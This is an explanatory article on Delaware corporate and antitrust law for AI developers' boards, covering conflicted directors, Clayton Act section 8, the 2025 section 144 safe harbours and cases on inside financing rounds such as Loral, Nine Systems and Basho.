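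A board can also wall off a director who has a conflict. Suppose a cloud company has designated a director at an AI developer, and the developer is negotiating a $20 billion computing contract with that cloud company. If the director learns the highest price that the developer would pay, the cloud company may learn it too. The board has three recognised ways to withhold its lawyers' advice:

- It can agree the limits in advance, for example when the investor buys its shares.
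- It can openly form a committee without the director, and the committee can then hire its own lawyers.
- It can tell the director that their interests and the company's have become opposed on this matter, so that the director knows to hire a separate lawyer.

All three require the board to act openly. FairX's directors did none of these things and instead stopped telling Weiss what was going on, so the company lost its claim to confidentiality.

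The exclusion should also cover only the matters in which the director has a conflict. Judges have approved of directors meeting without a colleague who has a stake in the matter, and have criticised boards that let such a person stay in the meeting. But Laster and Zeberkiewicz say the law is largely unsettled on whether a board can repeatedly delegate important business to a committee of every director except an unwelcome one. The developer in the example could exclude the cloud company's designee from the contract negotiations, but would have more trouble justifying a permanent committee without the designee that also handled hiring, research and fundraising.

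### Business opportunities and charter waivers

Investors in AI often own stakes in several AI companies, which creates another loyalty problem. A director may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company or pass it to their fund. In the classic case, Charles Guth, the president of Loft, a chain of candy stores with soda fountains, acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money and staff. In 1939 the Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to Loft. Judges now consider whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company could reasonably expect to get it, and whether taking it would put the director in conflict with their duties.

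Applied strictly, this rule would make it hard for venture capitalists to sit on boards. For example, if a robotics start-up asks a fund for $50 million, and one of the fund's partners is a director of an AI developer that might want to buy the start-up, the partner might have to offer the deal to the developer first. A partner with six board seats might owe the same offer to six companies.

Section 122(17) of the Delaware statute, adopted in 2000, lets a company give up in advance its claim to specified opportunities or categories of opportunity, either in its charter or by a board decision. Venture-backed start-ups commonly include such a waiver in their charters, usually with an exception for opportunities offered to someone solely as a director of the company. Under a typical waiver, the fund could invest if the robotics founder approached it in the ordinary way, but it could not take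 over the deal if the founder had written to the partner, as a director of the developer, to propose a merger.

A waiver of this kind does not let the director use the developer's secrets or favour the fund in a board vote, but misuse can be hard to prove. In *Alarm.com v. ABS Capital* (2018), an investment firm that had held seats on Alarm.com's board later invested in a competitor, and Alarm.com accused it of using trade secrets. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Alarm.com had accepted that the firm could invest in competitors, and the court would not infer misuse from the investment alone. An AI developer that agrees to a broad waiver should therefore assume that its investors will back its rivals, and be careful about what it shows those investors.

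### Sitting on the boards of rival developers

A charter waiver has no effect on federal antitrust law. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids a person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The ban applies without proof that the companies colluded or that customers suffered. The usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards. In 2009, for example, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board as the two companies' products increasingly overlapped and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating.

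The ban applies only if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold, about $54 million in 2026. Even then, there is no violation if either company's sales in competition with the other are below about $5.4 million or less than 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

Two leading AI developers would easily exceed these limits, but a very large technology company might not. A company with $700 billion of annual sales could sell almost $14 billion of AI services in competition with a developer and stay below 2% of its total sales. The statute also usually gives a director a year to leave if it did not cover the two companies when the director joined the board. This helps directors of AI developers, because the developers' customers sometimes start building their own models.

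An investment firm cannot safely avoid section 8 by sending a different partner to each board. The FTC and the Justice Department argue that the firm then holds both seats through its deputies, and some judges have accepted this theory.

It is less clear whether section 8 covers board observers. The text mentions only directors and officers, but an observer can learn a rival's prices and product plans as easily as a director can. In January 2025 the two agencies argued, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that companies should not be able to avoid the ban by using observers. Musk was challenging, among other things, the observer seat that Microsoft had given up the previous July. The agencies' view does not bind judges, and there is little case law on the question. The wording supports the companies' position, though an observer who passed sensitive information between competitors could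 still create liability under other antitrust rules.

Companies can also learn about a rival without sending anyone to its board meetings. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant rights to equity and shares of revenue, and some consultation and control rights over the developers. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled staff, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. They did not find that any of the partnerships broke the law.

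Reid Hoffman's departure from OpenAI's board shows how quickly such conflicts can accumulate. Hoffman was a partner at the venture firm Greylock, a director of Microsoft, and a recent co-founder of Inflection AI, which was building its own models. His charitable foundation had also invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm, although no investor had designated him as a director. In March 2023 he announced that he was leaving the board to avoid potential conflicts with Greylock's investments in companies that used OpenAI's technology. Musk's lawsuit later alleged that Hoffman had violated section 8 by serving on the Microsoft and OpenAI boards at the same time.

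If Hoffman had stayed and abstained when necessary, he might have had to leave the room whenever the board discussed Microsoft, the prices OpenAI charged start-ups, or a new product that would compete with a Greylock company. Resigning dealt with all of these conflicts at once, but OpenAI's board lost one of its most experienced business people eight months before it dismissed Sam Altman.

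## How a court decides how closely to review a board decision

Directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty under every standard of review, but the standard determines how much a judge defers to their decisions. *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026) explains how the standards differ for claims that directors were careless. Under the business judgement rule, the stockholder has to show gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, it is enough that the directors acted outside the range of reasonable conduct. Under entire fairness, carelessness counts against the defendants if it made the process unfair.

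A judge chooses the standard of review by asking whether any director had a stake in the decision, whether most of the board had none, whether a controlling stockholder was on both sides of the deal, and whether people without a stake approved it.

### From one conflicted director to a controlling stockholder

The judge begins with the business judgement rule, so a stockholder who sues must first allege, and later prove, facts that displace it. Stockholders usually do this by showing that directors were interested or lacked independence. A director is interested if they are on the other side of the deal, or if they stand to gain something from it that stockholders in general do not and that is big enough to affect their judgement. A director with nothing to gain lacks independence if a job, a family relationship or some other close tie to an interested person would affect their judgement.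 Delaware's statute combines the two ideas in the term "disinterested director".

The business judgement rule normally still applies when one or two directors have a conflict but most of the board is disinterested, unless a conflicted director dominated the others or hid the conflict from them. If a majority had a conflict, the court reviews the decision for entire fairness, and the defendants must prove that it was fair.

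A court may review a board decision more closely when the company has a controlling stockholder, even if most directors have no stake of their own. Directors may hesitate to refuse someone who can replace them, and the other stockholders may worry about what the controller will do if they vote no. So when a controller uses its power to get something from the company that the other stockholders do not get, the defendants have to prove that the deal was fair. The business judgement rule still applies when a majority holder has the company pay a dividend in proportion to shares, because the holder gets more money than anyone else only by owning more shares.

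Defendants can recover some or all of the judge's deference if a special committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested stockholders approves the deal. How much deference they recover has changed several times since the 1980s.

A sale of control usually brings enhanced scrutiny even if every director is disinterested. The judge considers whether the directors' aim was reasonable and whether they pursued it in a reasonable way. At trial the directors must show that both were reasonable, but Cook stressed that the stockholder must first allege facts suggesting that the directors fell short.

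The standard also affects what a lawsuit costs. A judge can often dismiss a business judgement case before the parties exchange evidence. Fairness depends on facts about price and negotiation, so a judge usually can't dismiss a case under entire fairness review that early, and defendants have a reason to settle even if they expect to win. The judge may still dismiss individual directors early. If the charter exempts directors from damages for carelessness, a disinterested director remains a defendant only if the stockholder alleges disloyalty or bad faith.

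### How judges treated controlling stockholders

In *Weinberger* (1983), which arose from Signal's buyout of UOP's other stockholders, the Delaware Supreme Court required those who stood on both sides of a deal to prove that it was fair. Lawyers then looked for ways to make a controller's deal resemble one between unrelated parties. They settled on two, according to the court's account in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026): a committee of independent directors and a vote of the stockholders unconnected with the controller.

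At first, approval by minority shareholders or an independent committee gave defendants only limited help. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the court held that an informed vote by most of the minority shares shifted the burden to the plaintiff to prove the deal unfair. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), it held that approval by an effective independent committee did the same. But the standard was still entire fairness, and defendants still faced years of litigation.

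*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), known as *MFW*, offered controllers more lenient review if they used both protections. The business judgement rule would apply to a buyout if the controller made it conditional on approval by both a committee and the minority shareholders. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its own advisers, able to reject the deal definitively and careful in negotiating the price. The shareholders' vote had to be informed and uncoerced.

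*MFW* concerned a controller buying out the other stockholders, and for ten years it was unclear whether smaller deals with a controller also needed both a committee and a stockholder vote to avoid fairness review. In *Match* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they did, and that every member of the committee must be independent. A majority holder that rented a data centre to its own AI developer would therefore need both protections to avoid fairness review of the lease.

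### Section 144 after Senate Bill 21

Within a year, the legislature reversed much of *Match*. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), which the governor signed on 25 March, rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute. The section now contains safe harbours. If a deal satisfies one, a court cannot award damages against the directors and officers, or grant other remedies such as an order stopping the deal, because of the conflict. In a controller's deal, the safe harbour also protects the controller.

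| Kind of deal | Approval by directors | Approval by stockholders | What the safe harbour requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a director or officer, or a business in which they have a role or a financial interest | Most of the disinterested directors on the board or a committee; it must be a committee if most of the board has a conflict | Most of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders | Either |
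| With a controlling stockholder | Most of the disinterested directors on a committee with power to negotiate and reject the deal | The same vote, which must be a condition of the deal | Either |
| A controller taking the company private | The same committee approval | The same vote | Both |

In every row of the table, the defendants can instead rely on the deal's fairness to the company and its stockholders. The directors who approve a deal must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If the statute requires a committee, it must have at least two members, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested.

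These terms are easier to meet than those in *Match*. A controller needs only one form of approval unless it is taking the company private. If a judge later decides that one committee member had a conflict, the approval still counts as long as most of the disinterested members supported it. A controller relying on a stockholder vote no longer has to make the deal conditional on that vote before bargaining starts, because the statute requires only that the condition be in place when the deal goes to stockholders.

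Even at a company that has never sold shares to the public, "going private" includes any controller's deal that cancels or acquires all or nearly all of the other stockholders' shares.

### Who counts as a controller

Under the amended statute, a person is a controlling stockholder if they meet any of three tests:

- They own or control most of the votes in the election of directors.
- They have the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board or hold most of its votes.
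- They have at least one-third of the votes and the power to exercise managerial authority over the company, and together these give them power equivalent to a majority holder's.

As worded, the second test could cover a trust or foundation that elects most of a developer's board. The third test requires a third of the votes plus the capacity to exercise managerial authority, and under the statute the combination must amount to majority control. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) describes the test without that last requirement. A fund with 34% of the votes, two board seats and ordinary vetoes would probably fail the test, but a founder with 34% who also ran the company might meet it.

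Several investors can form a "control group" if an agreement or understanding among them gives them joint control. Buying the same series of stock would not be enough.

Before the bill, a stockholder could control a company with less than a third of the votes, and could also control a single transaction without controlling the company generally. The Court of Chancery found the second kind of control in *Basho*, where a venture investor had used its vetoes to cut off a start-up's other funding. The new definition does not cover control of a single transaction. An investor that makes itself the only available source of money can therefore probably avoid a controller's duties if it stays below one-third of the votes and cannot choose most of the board. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic do not count towards the one-third threshold.

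### Designated directors and independence

Under Section 144(d)(3), if an investor or other person with a material interest in a deal designated, nominated or voted for a director, that fact is not "of itself" evidence that the director has a conflict. Judges had held much the same for decades, since somebody has to nominate every director.

A court will not infer that a director has a conflict just because an investor appointed them, but the director's other ties to the investor can create one. Suppose a cloud company fills two board seats at an AI developer, one with its own head of strategy and the other with a retired chip executive who has never worked for the cloud company. When the developer negotiates a computing contract with the cloud company, the head of strategy has a conflict because of their job. The retired executive can count as disinterested, unless something else connects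 them to the cloud company.

Directors get more protection if their company has a class of stock listed on a national securities exchange. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, the court presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. A stockholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. If the deal is with a controller, the board must also apply the exchange's test to the director's ties with the controller. Directors of a private AI developer cannot use the presumption because the company has no listed stock.

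Despite the safe harbours, a stockholder can still seek a court order on the ground that a deal broke the charter, the bylaws or the statute's own procedures. Mayer Brown points out that the safe harbours also do not protect an investor that knowingly helps a director breach their duties, which is part of what Zync accuses Porsche of doing.

### The challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway*

Six weeks after the governor signed the bill, Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy, sued its majority stockholder and its former chief executive. Clearway had bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from the majority stockholder for $117 million, which Rutledge said was too much. A committee had approved the purchase, but the other stockholders had not voted on it. The defendants would have faced entire fairness review under *Match*, but the committee's approval might be enough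 to end the case under the new text.

Rutledge argued that the bill violated Delaware's constitution in two ways. It took away part of the Court of Chancery's historic power to remedy breaches of duty, and it applied to deals that companies had already made. (The bill exempted only lawsuits that were pending or complete by 17 February 2025.)

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. The legislature may not abolish part of the Court of Chancery's constitutional jurisdiction without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere, but the Supreme Court found that it had not done so. Chancery still hears these claims and decides whether a deal meets the statute's conditions, and the legislature changed only the rules Chancery applies. The legislature had made comparable changes before, such as letting charters exempt directors from damages for carelessness.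 On the second argument, the Supreme Court doubted that Rutledge had any property right in the old standard of review, and held that the legislature had acted for a legitimate purpose in any case.

The court decided whether the constitution allowed the legislature to pass the bill. It presumes that statutes are constitutional and strikes one down only if its invalidity is beyond doubt. It did not decide whether the legislature should have passed the bill, or whether Clearway's purchase was fair or qualified for a safe harbour.

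### The first decisions under the new text

In *Ayers v. Foley*, Lori Will (2026), a judge on the Court of Chancery, was the first to interpret the presumption for listed companies. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had given its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million of stock to stay for three more years. Two committees of directors who met the New York Stock Exchange's independence rules had approved the award. Will read "substantial" to mean that the facts must be important, so a stockholder cannot rebut the presumption by alleging many trivial ones. She found the allegations against three directors too weak to establish a conflicted majority and dismissed the claims about the award. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, the ties that failed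 to rebut the presumption included shared board service, business relationships and minority co-investments in professional sports teams.

The same directors were less successful in defending their own pay. They had raised it three years in a row and added a one-off grant of $100,000 in stock for each non-employee director. Committee members who set their own pay are not disinterested, and stockholders had not voted to approve the amounts, so Will applied entire fairness and let the claim proceed against the directors who had approved the awards.

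Two months later, *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, 2026) became the first ruling on whether a deal qualified for a safe harbour. It concerned the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of sweeteners, to a company belonging to Martin Franklin, whose son Michael was Whole Earth's chief executive. According to the complaint, Michael secretly sent his father's firm a report that valued Whole Earth at $9.73 a share when the stock was trading at $3.84. The father's company later offered $4.00 and eventually paid $4.875.

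After the offer arrived, the board asked Michael to promise in writing not to share information about the sale. He refused, and the board put him on leave. An investigation then found that he had leaked confidential information, although the investigators neither interviewed him nor collected his documents. Michael resigned as chief executive but remained a director. The board then sent him confidential papers about the sale and let him attend a meeting where the special committee reported on his father's offer.

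Four of the seven directors counted as disinterested, and Will was fairly demanding about what would disqualify them. Will did not disqualify a director who had earned at least $12 million working for the company's executive chairman, in a job that had ended a decade earlier, or another who had received more than $2 million over the years for sitting on a different board alongside Martin Franklin.

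The deal still failed to qualify for a safe harbour at this stage, because the board's handling of Michael could amount to gross negligence. The support of about 81% of the eligible stock did not help the defendants either, because the company had told stockholders that Michael received no information about the process. Will also held that the stockholder has the burden of alleging facts that suggest a safe harbour's conditions were not met, and that enhanced scrutiny is not the test for whether they were. In a sale of control, the directors must still pursue the best price, but the safe harbour requires only that they do so in good faith and without gross negligence.

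The court nevertheless dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors, because the charter protected them from damages for carelessness and the complaint did not allege that they had acted in bad faith. The claims continued against Michael and the executive chairman, who had arranged a $1.4 million consulting contract for himself. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) cites these dismissals as evidence that Delaware protects directors well. *Takeover Statutes* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, expresses doubt that boards can learn much from the ruling about an ordinary sale. Both readings are reasonable. *Dodiya* shows that the safe harbours have limits, but few boards will come near the one the court found.

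### The argument over the reform

Supporters of the bill said the old rules were expensive and hard to predict. A company had to work through decades of case law to learn how to approve a deal, and after *Match* even a modest contract with a controller could lead to a fairness trial. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, promised "clarity and predictability" in a statement reported by Klehr Harrison (2025). Micheletti and colleagues add that a minority vote used to require most of the outstanding shares, which was hard to get at companies whose small investors rarely vote.

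The state also feared losing business. *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights* (Aiello, Neuwirth and colleagues, 2025) describes the bill as partly an attempt to keep large numbers of companies from leaving for other states. SpaceX had already moved to Texas in 2024. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented Delaware in *Rutledge*, notes that state officials wanted to protect the revenue from companies that incorporate there. The bill passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 32 to 7.

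It is unclear whether the bill has kept companies in Delaware. Fidelity National Financial left for Nevada in June 2025, eleven weeks after the bill became law. One departure is weak evidence, but a company whose leaders want as little litigation as possible may still prefer another state.

Opponents called the bill unconstitutional and a break with established Delaware law, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the constitutional argument. The other objection is stronger, because the bill does not remove the practical concern behind *Match*. Committee members may want to keep their seats, and a controller can often decide whether they do. A stockholder vote added a check by people who did not depend on the controller in that way, but most controller deals no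 longer require that vote.

The bill requires stockholders to have stronger facts to challenge a listed company's directors, but it also narrows the internal documents they can demand before suing. The stockholder in *Dodiya* relied on papers she obtained under the older, broader rules, including informal records of 18 committee meetings that had no minutes. She might have obtained some of these records under the bill too, because a judge can still order substitutes for missing minutes.

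A safe harbour most benefits directors and controllers with a conflict of interest. Disinterested directors already had the business judgement rule and, usually, a charter clause protecting them from damages for carelessness. No charter clause could protect a director or controller who profited from an unfair deal, but a safe harbour can. That protection is easy to defend for a routine contract that a capable committee has negotiated hard, but harder to defend for a very large contract between a developer and its controller if the only safeguard is a two-person committee that the controller's nominees selected.

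### One financing, three boards

Suppose a private AI developer with seven directors sells $2 billion of convertible notes to a venture fund. The fund has 20% of the votes and designated two of the directors, both partners in the fund. The other five have no connection with the fund.

The two partners have a conflict because of their jobs, but most of the board does not. If the five other directors know the material facts and at least three of them approve the notes in good faith and without gross negligence, the sale qualifies for the safe harbour without a committee. A stockholder who objects has to allege facts suggesting that one of the conditions was not met, for example that the partners concealed another bidder. Even if the stockholder succeeds, the business judgement rule may still protect the decision, because a majority of the board was disinterested.

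Now suppose the chief executive is personally buying $50 million of the notes, and a fourth director gets most of her income from advising the fund. Four of the seven directors now have a conflict, so even a unanimous vote of the full board no longer qualifies. Unless the board does more, the defendants have to prove that the process and the price were fair. To avoid this, the board can appoint the three remaining directors as a committee, and the approval of two of them is enough. It can also put the notes to a vote of the disinterested stockholders.

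In the final case, two directors are again conflicted, but the fund holds 55% of the votes, which makes it a controlling stockholder. The five disinterested directors can no longer protect the deal just by voting for it at a board meeting. They must act through a committee with express authority to negotiate and reject the notes, or the deal must depend on a stockholder vote.

That vote may be easier to win than it sounds. If the company has 100 million voting shares, the other stockholders hold 45 million. If they are all disinterested and holders of 30 million shares vote, the deal needs just over 15 million votes, or about a third of the shares the fund doesn't hold. The older standard would have required more than 22.5 million votes, and *Match* would have required committee approval as well. If the fund later bought out the other 45%, it would need both committee approval and the stockholder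 vote to qualify for the safe harbour.

The financing in *Drakes Landing* resembled the first version of this example, but the other stockholders had much more at stake. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in early 2025. Two investment funds that owned 25.5% of its stock, and had lent it nearly $109 million, offered new money if they could convert the old debt into shares at a low price. They settled on $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last financing, in 2021. The conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company.

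One of the funds had designated two directors, who did not vote when the board approved the preliminary terms. A committee of three disinterested directors then hired its own lawyers and bankers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a stockholder vote, but the company never held one.

Cook dismissed the stockholders' lawsuit in July 2026. Because MPower is a public benefit corporation, he relied on a separate safe harbour in section 365(b), which protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have made it. He did not decide whether a form of enhanced scrutiny applies when a public benefit corporation sells control. The stockholders had little left to argue because they had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had not been grossly negligent.

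## When a company's own investors finance it

MPower, the student lender in *Drakes Landing*, raised its rescue financing from two funds that already owned a quarter of its stock. Venture lawyers call a financing by existing investors an inside round. Start-ups have long relied on inside rounds, but Delaware judges rarely ruled on them until the years leading up to 2014, according to Morris Nichols' *Private Company Financings Delaware Court Provides Guidance*.

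Inside rounds often make sense because existing investors know the business, can decide within days and have money to protect. A fund that has put $50 million into a struggling developer may sensibly add $20 million that no newcomer would risk, because otherwise it will probably lose the first $50 million. But the fund's partners may also be directors of the company selling the stock, which obliges them to seek a high price even though their fund wants a low one.

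Competing bids from outsiders would normally keep the price fair, but outsiders often don't bid. Because they know less than the insiders, they worry that they will win only the deals the insiders consider overpriced. An existing investor may also hold a veto or a large liquidation preference, so a newcomer would have to bargain with both that investor and the company. If nobody else makes an offer, that may mean the insiders' price is the best available, or that the insiders left nobody else a realistic chance.

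### How a low price moves value

Suppose a developer is worth $900 million and needs $300 million. Its insiders buy $300 million of new stock at a "pre-money" valuation of $600 million, the value the deal puts on the company before the new cash arrives. They receive $300 million out of $900 million, or one third of the company. But the company is worth $1.2 billion once it has the cash, so their third is worth $400 million. That is $100 million more than they paid, and the old stockholders lose that amount.

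If the insiders owned 40% of the old stock, they bear $40 million of that loss. The remaining $60 million is a net transfer to them from the other stockholders.

| | Stake before | If the insiders buy all the new stock | If everyone buys in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | $360 million | Pay $300 million, end with $720 million: gain $60 million | Pay $120 million, end with $480 million: no gain |
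| Other holders | $540 million | Pay nothing, end with $480 million: lose $60 million | Pay $180 million, end with $720 million: no loss |

The last column shows a pro rata offer, in which every holder may buy new stock in proportion to what they already own. If they all buy their full share, nobody's percentage changes and nobody loses money from the low price. If the other holders buy only half of their share, they still lose $30 million. Employees and small investors often can't find the cash, so the offer protects them less than it protects a rival fund.

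A deal can also be unfair even when its headline price is fair. Suppose the insiders invest $300 million at the full $900 million pre-money valuation and receive 25% of the company, but their stock carries a liquidation preference of twice what they paid. If a buyer then pays $1.2 billion for the company, the insiders can take $600 million instead of the $300 million that 25% would bring.

### Fair dealing and fair price

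The defendants must prove that the deal was entirely fair if the insiders control the company or most of its board and the deal does not qualify for a section 144 safe harbour. The judge looks at fair dealing and fair price and reaches a single conclusion about both.

Fair dealing covers the whole history of the transaction. The judge asks who chose the timing, and whether the insiders helped create the cash shortage that made the deal urgent. The judge also asks who proposed the deal, who decided its structure, and whether anyone with the power to refuse bargained for the company. The judge then considers what the directors and stockholders knew when they approved the deal, and whether they approved it freely.

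Fair price covers anything that affects what the stock is worth, including the company's assets, earnings and prospects. The judge asks whether the price fell within a reasonable range, and does not need to settle on one correct figure at this stage. Experts usually offer a forecast of the company's future cash, discounted to its value today, and a comparison with similar companies or deals. Both methods involve a lot of judgement. A company that will produce $1 billion of cash a year indefinitely is worth $10 billion at a discount rate of 10%, but only $6.7 billion at 15%. The forecast itself is even less certain for an AI developer, whose revenue might triple or stall. A market check, in which the company asks outsiders what they would pay, is therefore often better evidence than any valuation model.

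Fair dealing and fair price affect each other, as Laster (2018) explained in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*. Hard bargaining by independent people is good evidence that the price was fair. Fraud or coercion can make a judge distrust a price even within the fair range, and award the other holders the better price that loyal directors might have obtained. But defendants do win under this standard, and Laster cited research finding that it leads to substantial damages only in exceptional cases.

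### *Loral*: a committee that did not look elsewhere

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Loral Space and Communications Inc. Consolidated Litigation* (2008) concerned a satellite company that had emerged from bankruptcy with one dominant investor, the investment firm MHR. MHR owned 35.9% of the stock, and three of its principals sat on Loral's eight-member board. Loral's new chief executive, Michael Targoff, had advised MHR and worked rent-free in its Manhattan offices. In spring 2006 he proposed that MHR invest $300 million, more than half of Loral's stock market value.

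The board appointed a two-member committee to negotiate. Its chair, John Harkey, was a close friend of MHR's founder, and MHR's marketing material listed Harkey as an adviser. During the talks, he asked MHR to invest in his restaurant company. He also forwarded MHR an email that set out the committee's fallback position. The other member, a retired accountant, had no ties to MHR but was often confused about how the negotiations stood.

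The committee believed it had to raise $300 million quickly, all in equity. Loral's regular bank, Morgan Stanley, had suggested a smaller public share sale combined with bank credit, but the committee rejected the idea. It hired a small investment bank with no satellite experience. That bank contacted no other investors before the committee settled the main terms at a one-day meeting in MHR's offices. When Goldman Sachs showed interest in investing up to $100 million, the committee's bank dismissed the sum as too small. Yet Targoff later testified that there had been no deadline, and the parties took another four months to sign.

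MHR received convertible preferred stock with a 7.5% dividend, compared with a median of 5.0% in similar deals. It could convert the stock at 12% above the market price, compared with a median of 19.8%. MHR also gained a veto over almost any major decision, the potential to own 63% of the equity, and a $6.75 million placement fee, even though it bought the stock itself.

MHR argued that it deserved good terms for taking such a large risk alone. The judge, Leo Strine, replied that MHR had insisted on taking it alone. MHR had refused to "backstop" an offer to all the stockholders, which would have meant promising to buy whatever they didn't buy. Strine also distrusted the bank's opinion that the price was fair. The bank had added five percentage points to its discount rate without a basis in theory or market data, and its head had told a colleague to leave out figures that made Loral look more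 valuable.

Strine found the deal unfair and rewrote it. MHR had to exchange its preferred stock for about 9.5 million non-voting common shares at $30.85 each, a price he set by averaging the market price at signing and MHR's internal valuation. That was only 70 cents above the $30.15 at which MHR could already convert, so the ruling mostly took away the vetoes and the dividends, which Loral was to pay in more stock. Compass Lexecon's *In Re Loral Space & Communications Consolidated Litigation*, a summary by the plaintiffs' expert's firm, reports that MHR could have obtained at least 14.8 million shares under the original deal. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2009, according to Young Conaway's *Delaware Transactional & Corporate Law Update* (2018).

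Because MHR bore the remedy, Strine did not have to decide whether Harkey or the others were personally liable. He also gave little weight to the later fall in Loral's share price, since the fairness of a financing depends on what the parties knew when they agreed to it.

### *Nine Systems*: a fair price, reached unfairly

MHR obtained a good price for itself through a bad process. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Nine Systems Corporation Shareholders Litigation* (2014), the process was also bad, but the price was fair.

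Nine Systems, a young streaming-media company, reorganised its finances in 2002, greatly diluting some stockholders. Three investors owned 54% of the equity and more than 90% of the senior debt, and their designees sat on the board, according to Morris Nichols' *Court of Chancery Finds Breach of Fiduciary Duty in Private Company Recapitalization* (2014). No independent adviser valued the company for the board.

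Wilson Sonsini reports that the court valued the equity at zero at the time of the deal, so the diluted stockholders lost nothing of value. But the reorganisation let the company buy new businesses, and four years later the company was sold for $175 million. The stockholders sued, and the case lasted six years.

The court held that the investors and their designees had breached their duties. Even a price that was more than fair could not make up for "a process that was beyond unfair", according to the opinion, quoted by Kentucky Business Entity Law (2015). Potter Anderson's *In re Nine Systems Corp. S'holders Litig* explains that the court awarded no damages because it considered the value of any opportunity a fair process might have given the stockholders too speculative. Instead, it awarded $2 million towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, though their lawyers had asked for nearly $12 million.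 Law360's *Del. Justices Uphold No-Damages Ruling On 'Unfair' Deal* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision not to award damages.

That penalty was small compared with a $175 million sale, but the defendants escaped damages only because the equity had been worthless. An investor who skips a careful process cannot count on a judge reaching the same conclusion years later, especially about a developer whose value is rising quickly.

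### *Basho*: using a veto to force a financing

Basho, a database start-up, was spending more than it earned and depended on regular sales of stock. In June 2012 the private equity firm Georgetown obtained a majority of Basho's Series F preferred stock, and with it a veto over any new stock that ranked equal to or above Series F. Georgetown's head, Chester Davenport, who sat on Basho's board, told colleagues that Georgetown was now Basho's only source of money until 2013.

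That autumn a venture firm offered to invest $10 million at a valuation of $71 million. Georgetown refused to consent and proposed a loan instead. The loan was supposed to let Basho draw $1.5 million a month, but Georgetown paid late after the first payment, and Davenport wrote that he was using the money to make the managers cooperate. Georgetown drove away a second venture firm in 2013, then sent mixed signals to a third, Southeast, while Basho's cash ran down. Davenport also threatened to sue the chief executive personally. By January 2014 the chairman feared that Basho would miss its next payroll, and Georgetown gave the board less than 20 hours to accept its terms.

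| | Southeast's proposal | Georgetown's deal |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $12.5 million, and up to $10 million later | $2.5 million |
| Dividend | 5% a year | 8% a year |
| Board seats | Two of nine for Southeast, and three for other holders of the new stock | Four of seven for Georgetown |
| Votes per common share on conversion | One | Ten |
| Fee to the investor | $100,000 once | $200,000 a year |

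Southeast never reached a final agreement with Basho, so its proposal is only a guide to what an outsider might have paid. But the defendants offered no expert evidence that their terms were fair. They argued that the price must have been reasonable because nobody had made a better offer. Laster rejected this argument because the defendants had driven the other bidders away.

Davenport owed duties to Basho as a director. Georgetown was a minority stockholder, so the plaintiffs had to prove that it had controlled this financing. Laster found that it had, but he stressed that using a veto would not have been enough by itself. Georgetown had also withheld loan payments, spread misinformation, threatened directors and manipulated Basho's investment bank. Basho's founder had voted for the deal, but he could still sue because he had objected at length and had no real alternative.

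To set damages, Laster used two valuations that Basho had commissioned for tax purposes, one from before Georgetown's squeeze and one from the time of the deal. The common stock had fallen from 43 cents to 13 cents a share, and the plaintiffs' holdings had fallen from $20.3 million to $2.8 million. He ordered Georgetown and Davenport to pay the difference, about $17.5 million. The remaining $2.8 million was lost after Georgetown took control, arranged a series of deals between Basho and itself, and turned down outside money. Laster held Georgetown, Davenport and a colleague liable for that loss too. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

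Georgetown would have a better defence under the 2025 definition of a controlling stockholder, but Davenport would still have owed duties as a director. MHR would probably still count as Loral's controller, because it had more than a third of the votes and had chosen the chief executive.

### Protecting the other holders

A pro rata offer with a backstop deals with the conflict most directly. The other holders can keep their percentages, and the company still raises the full amount if they decline. They need enough time and financial information to make a real choice. If the company cannot wait, the insiders can buy first and the other holders can buy on the same terms a few weeks later.

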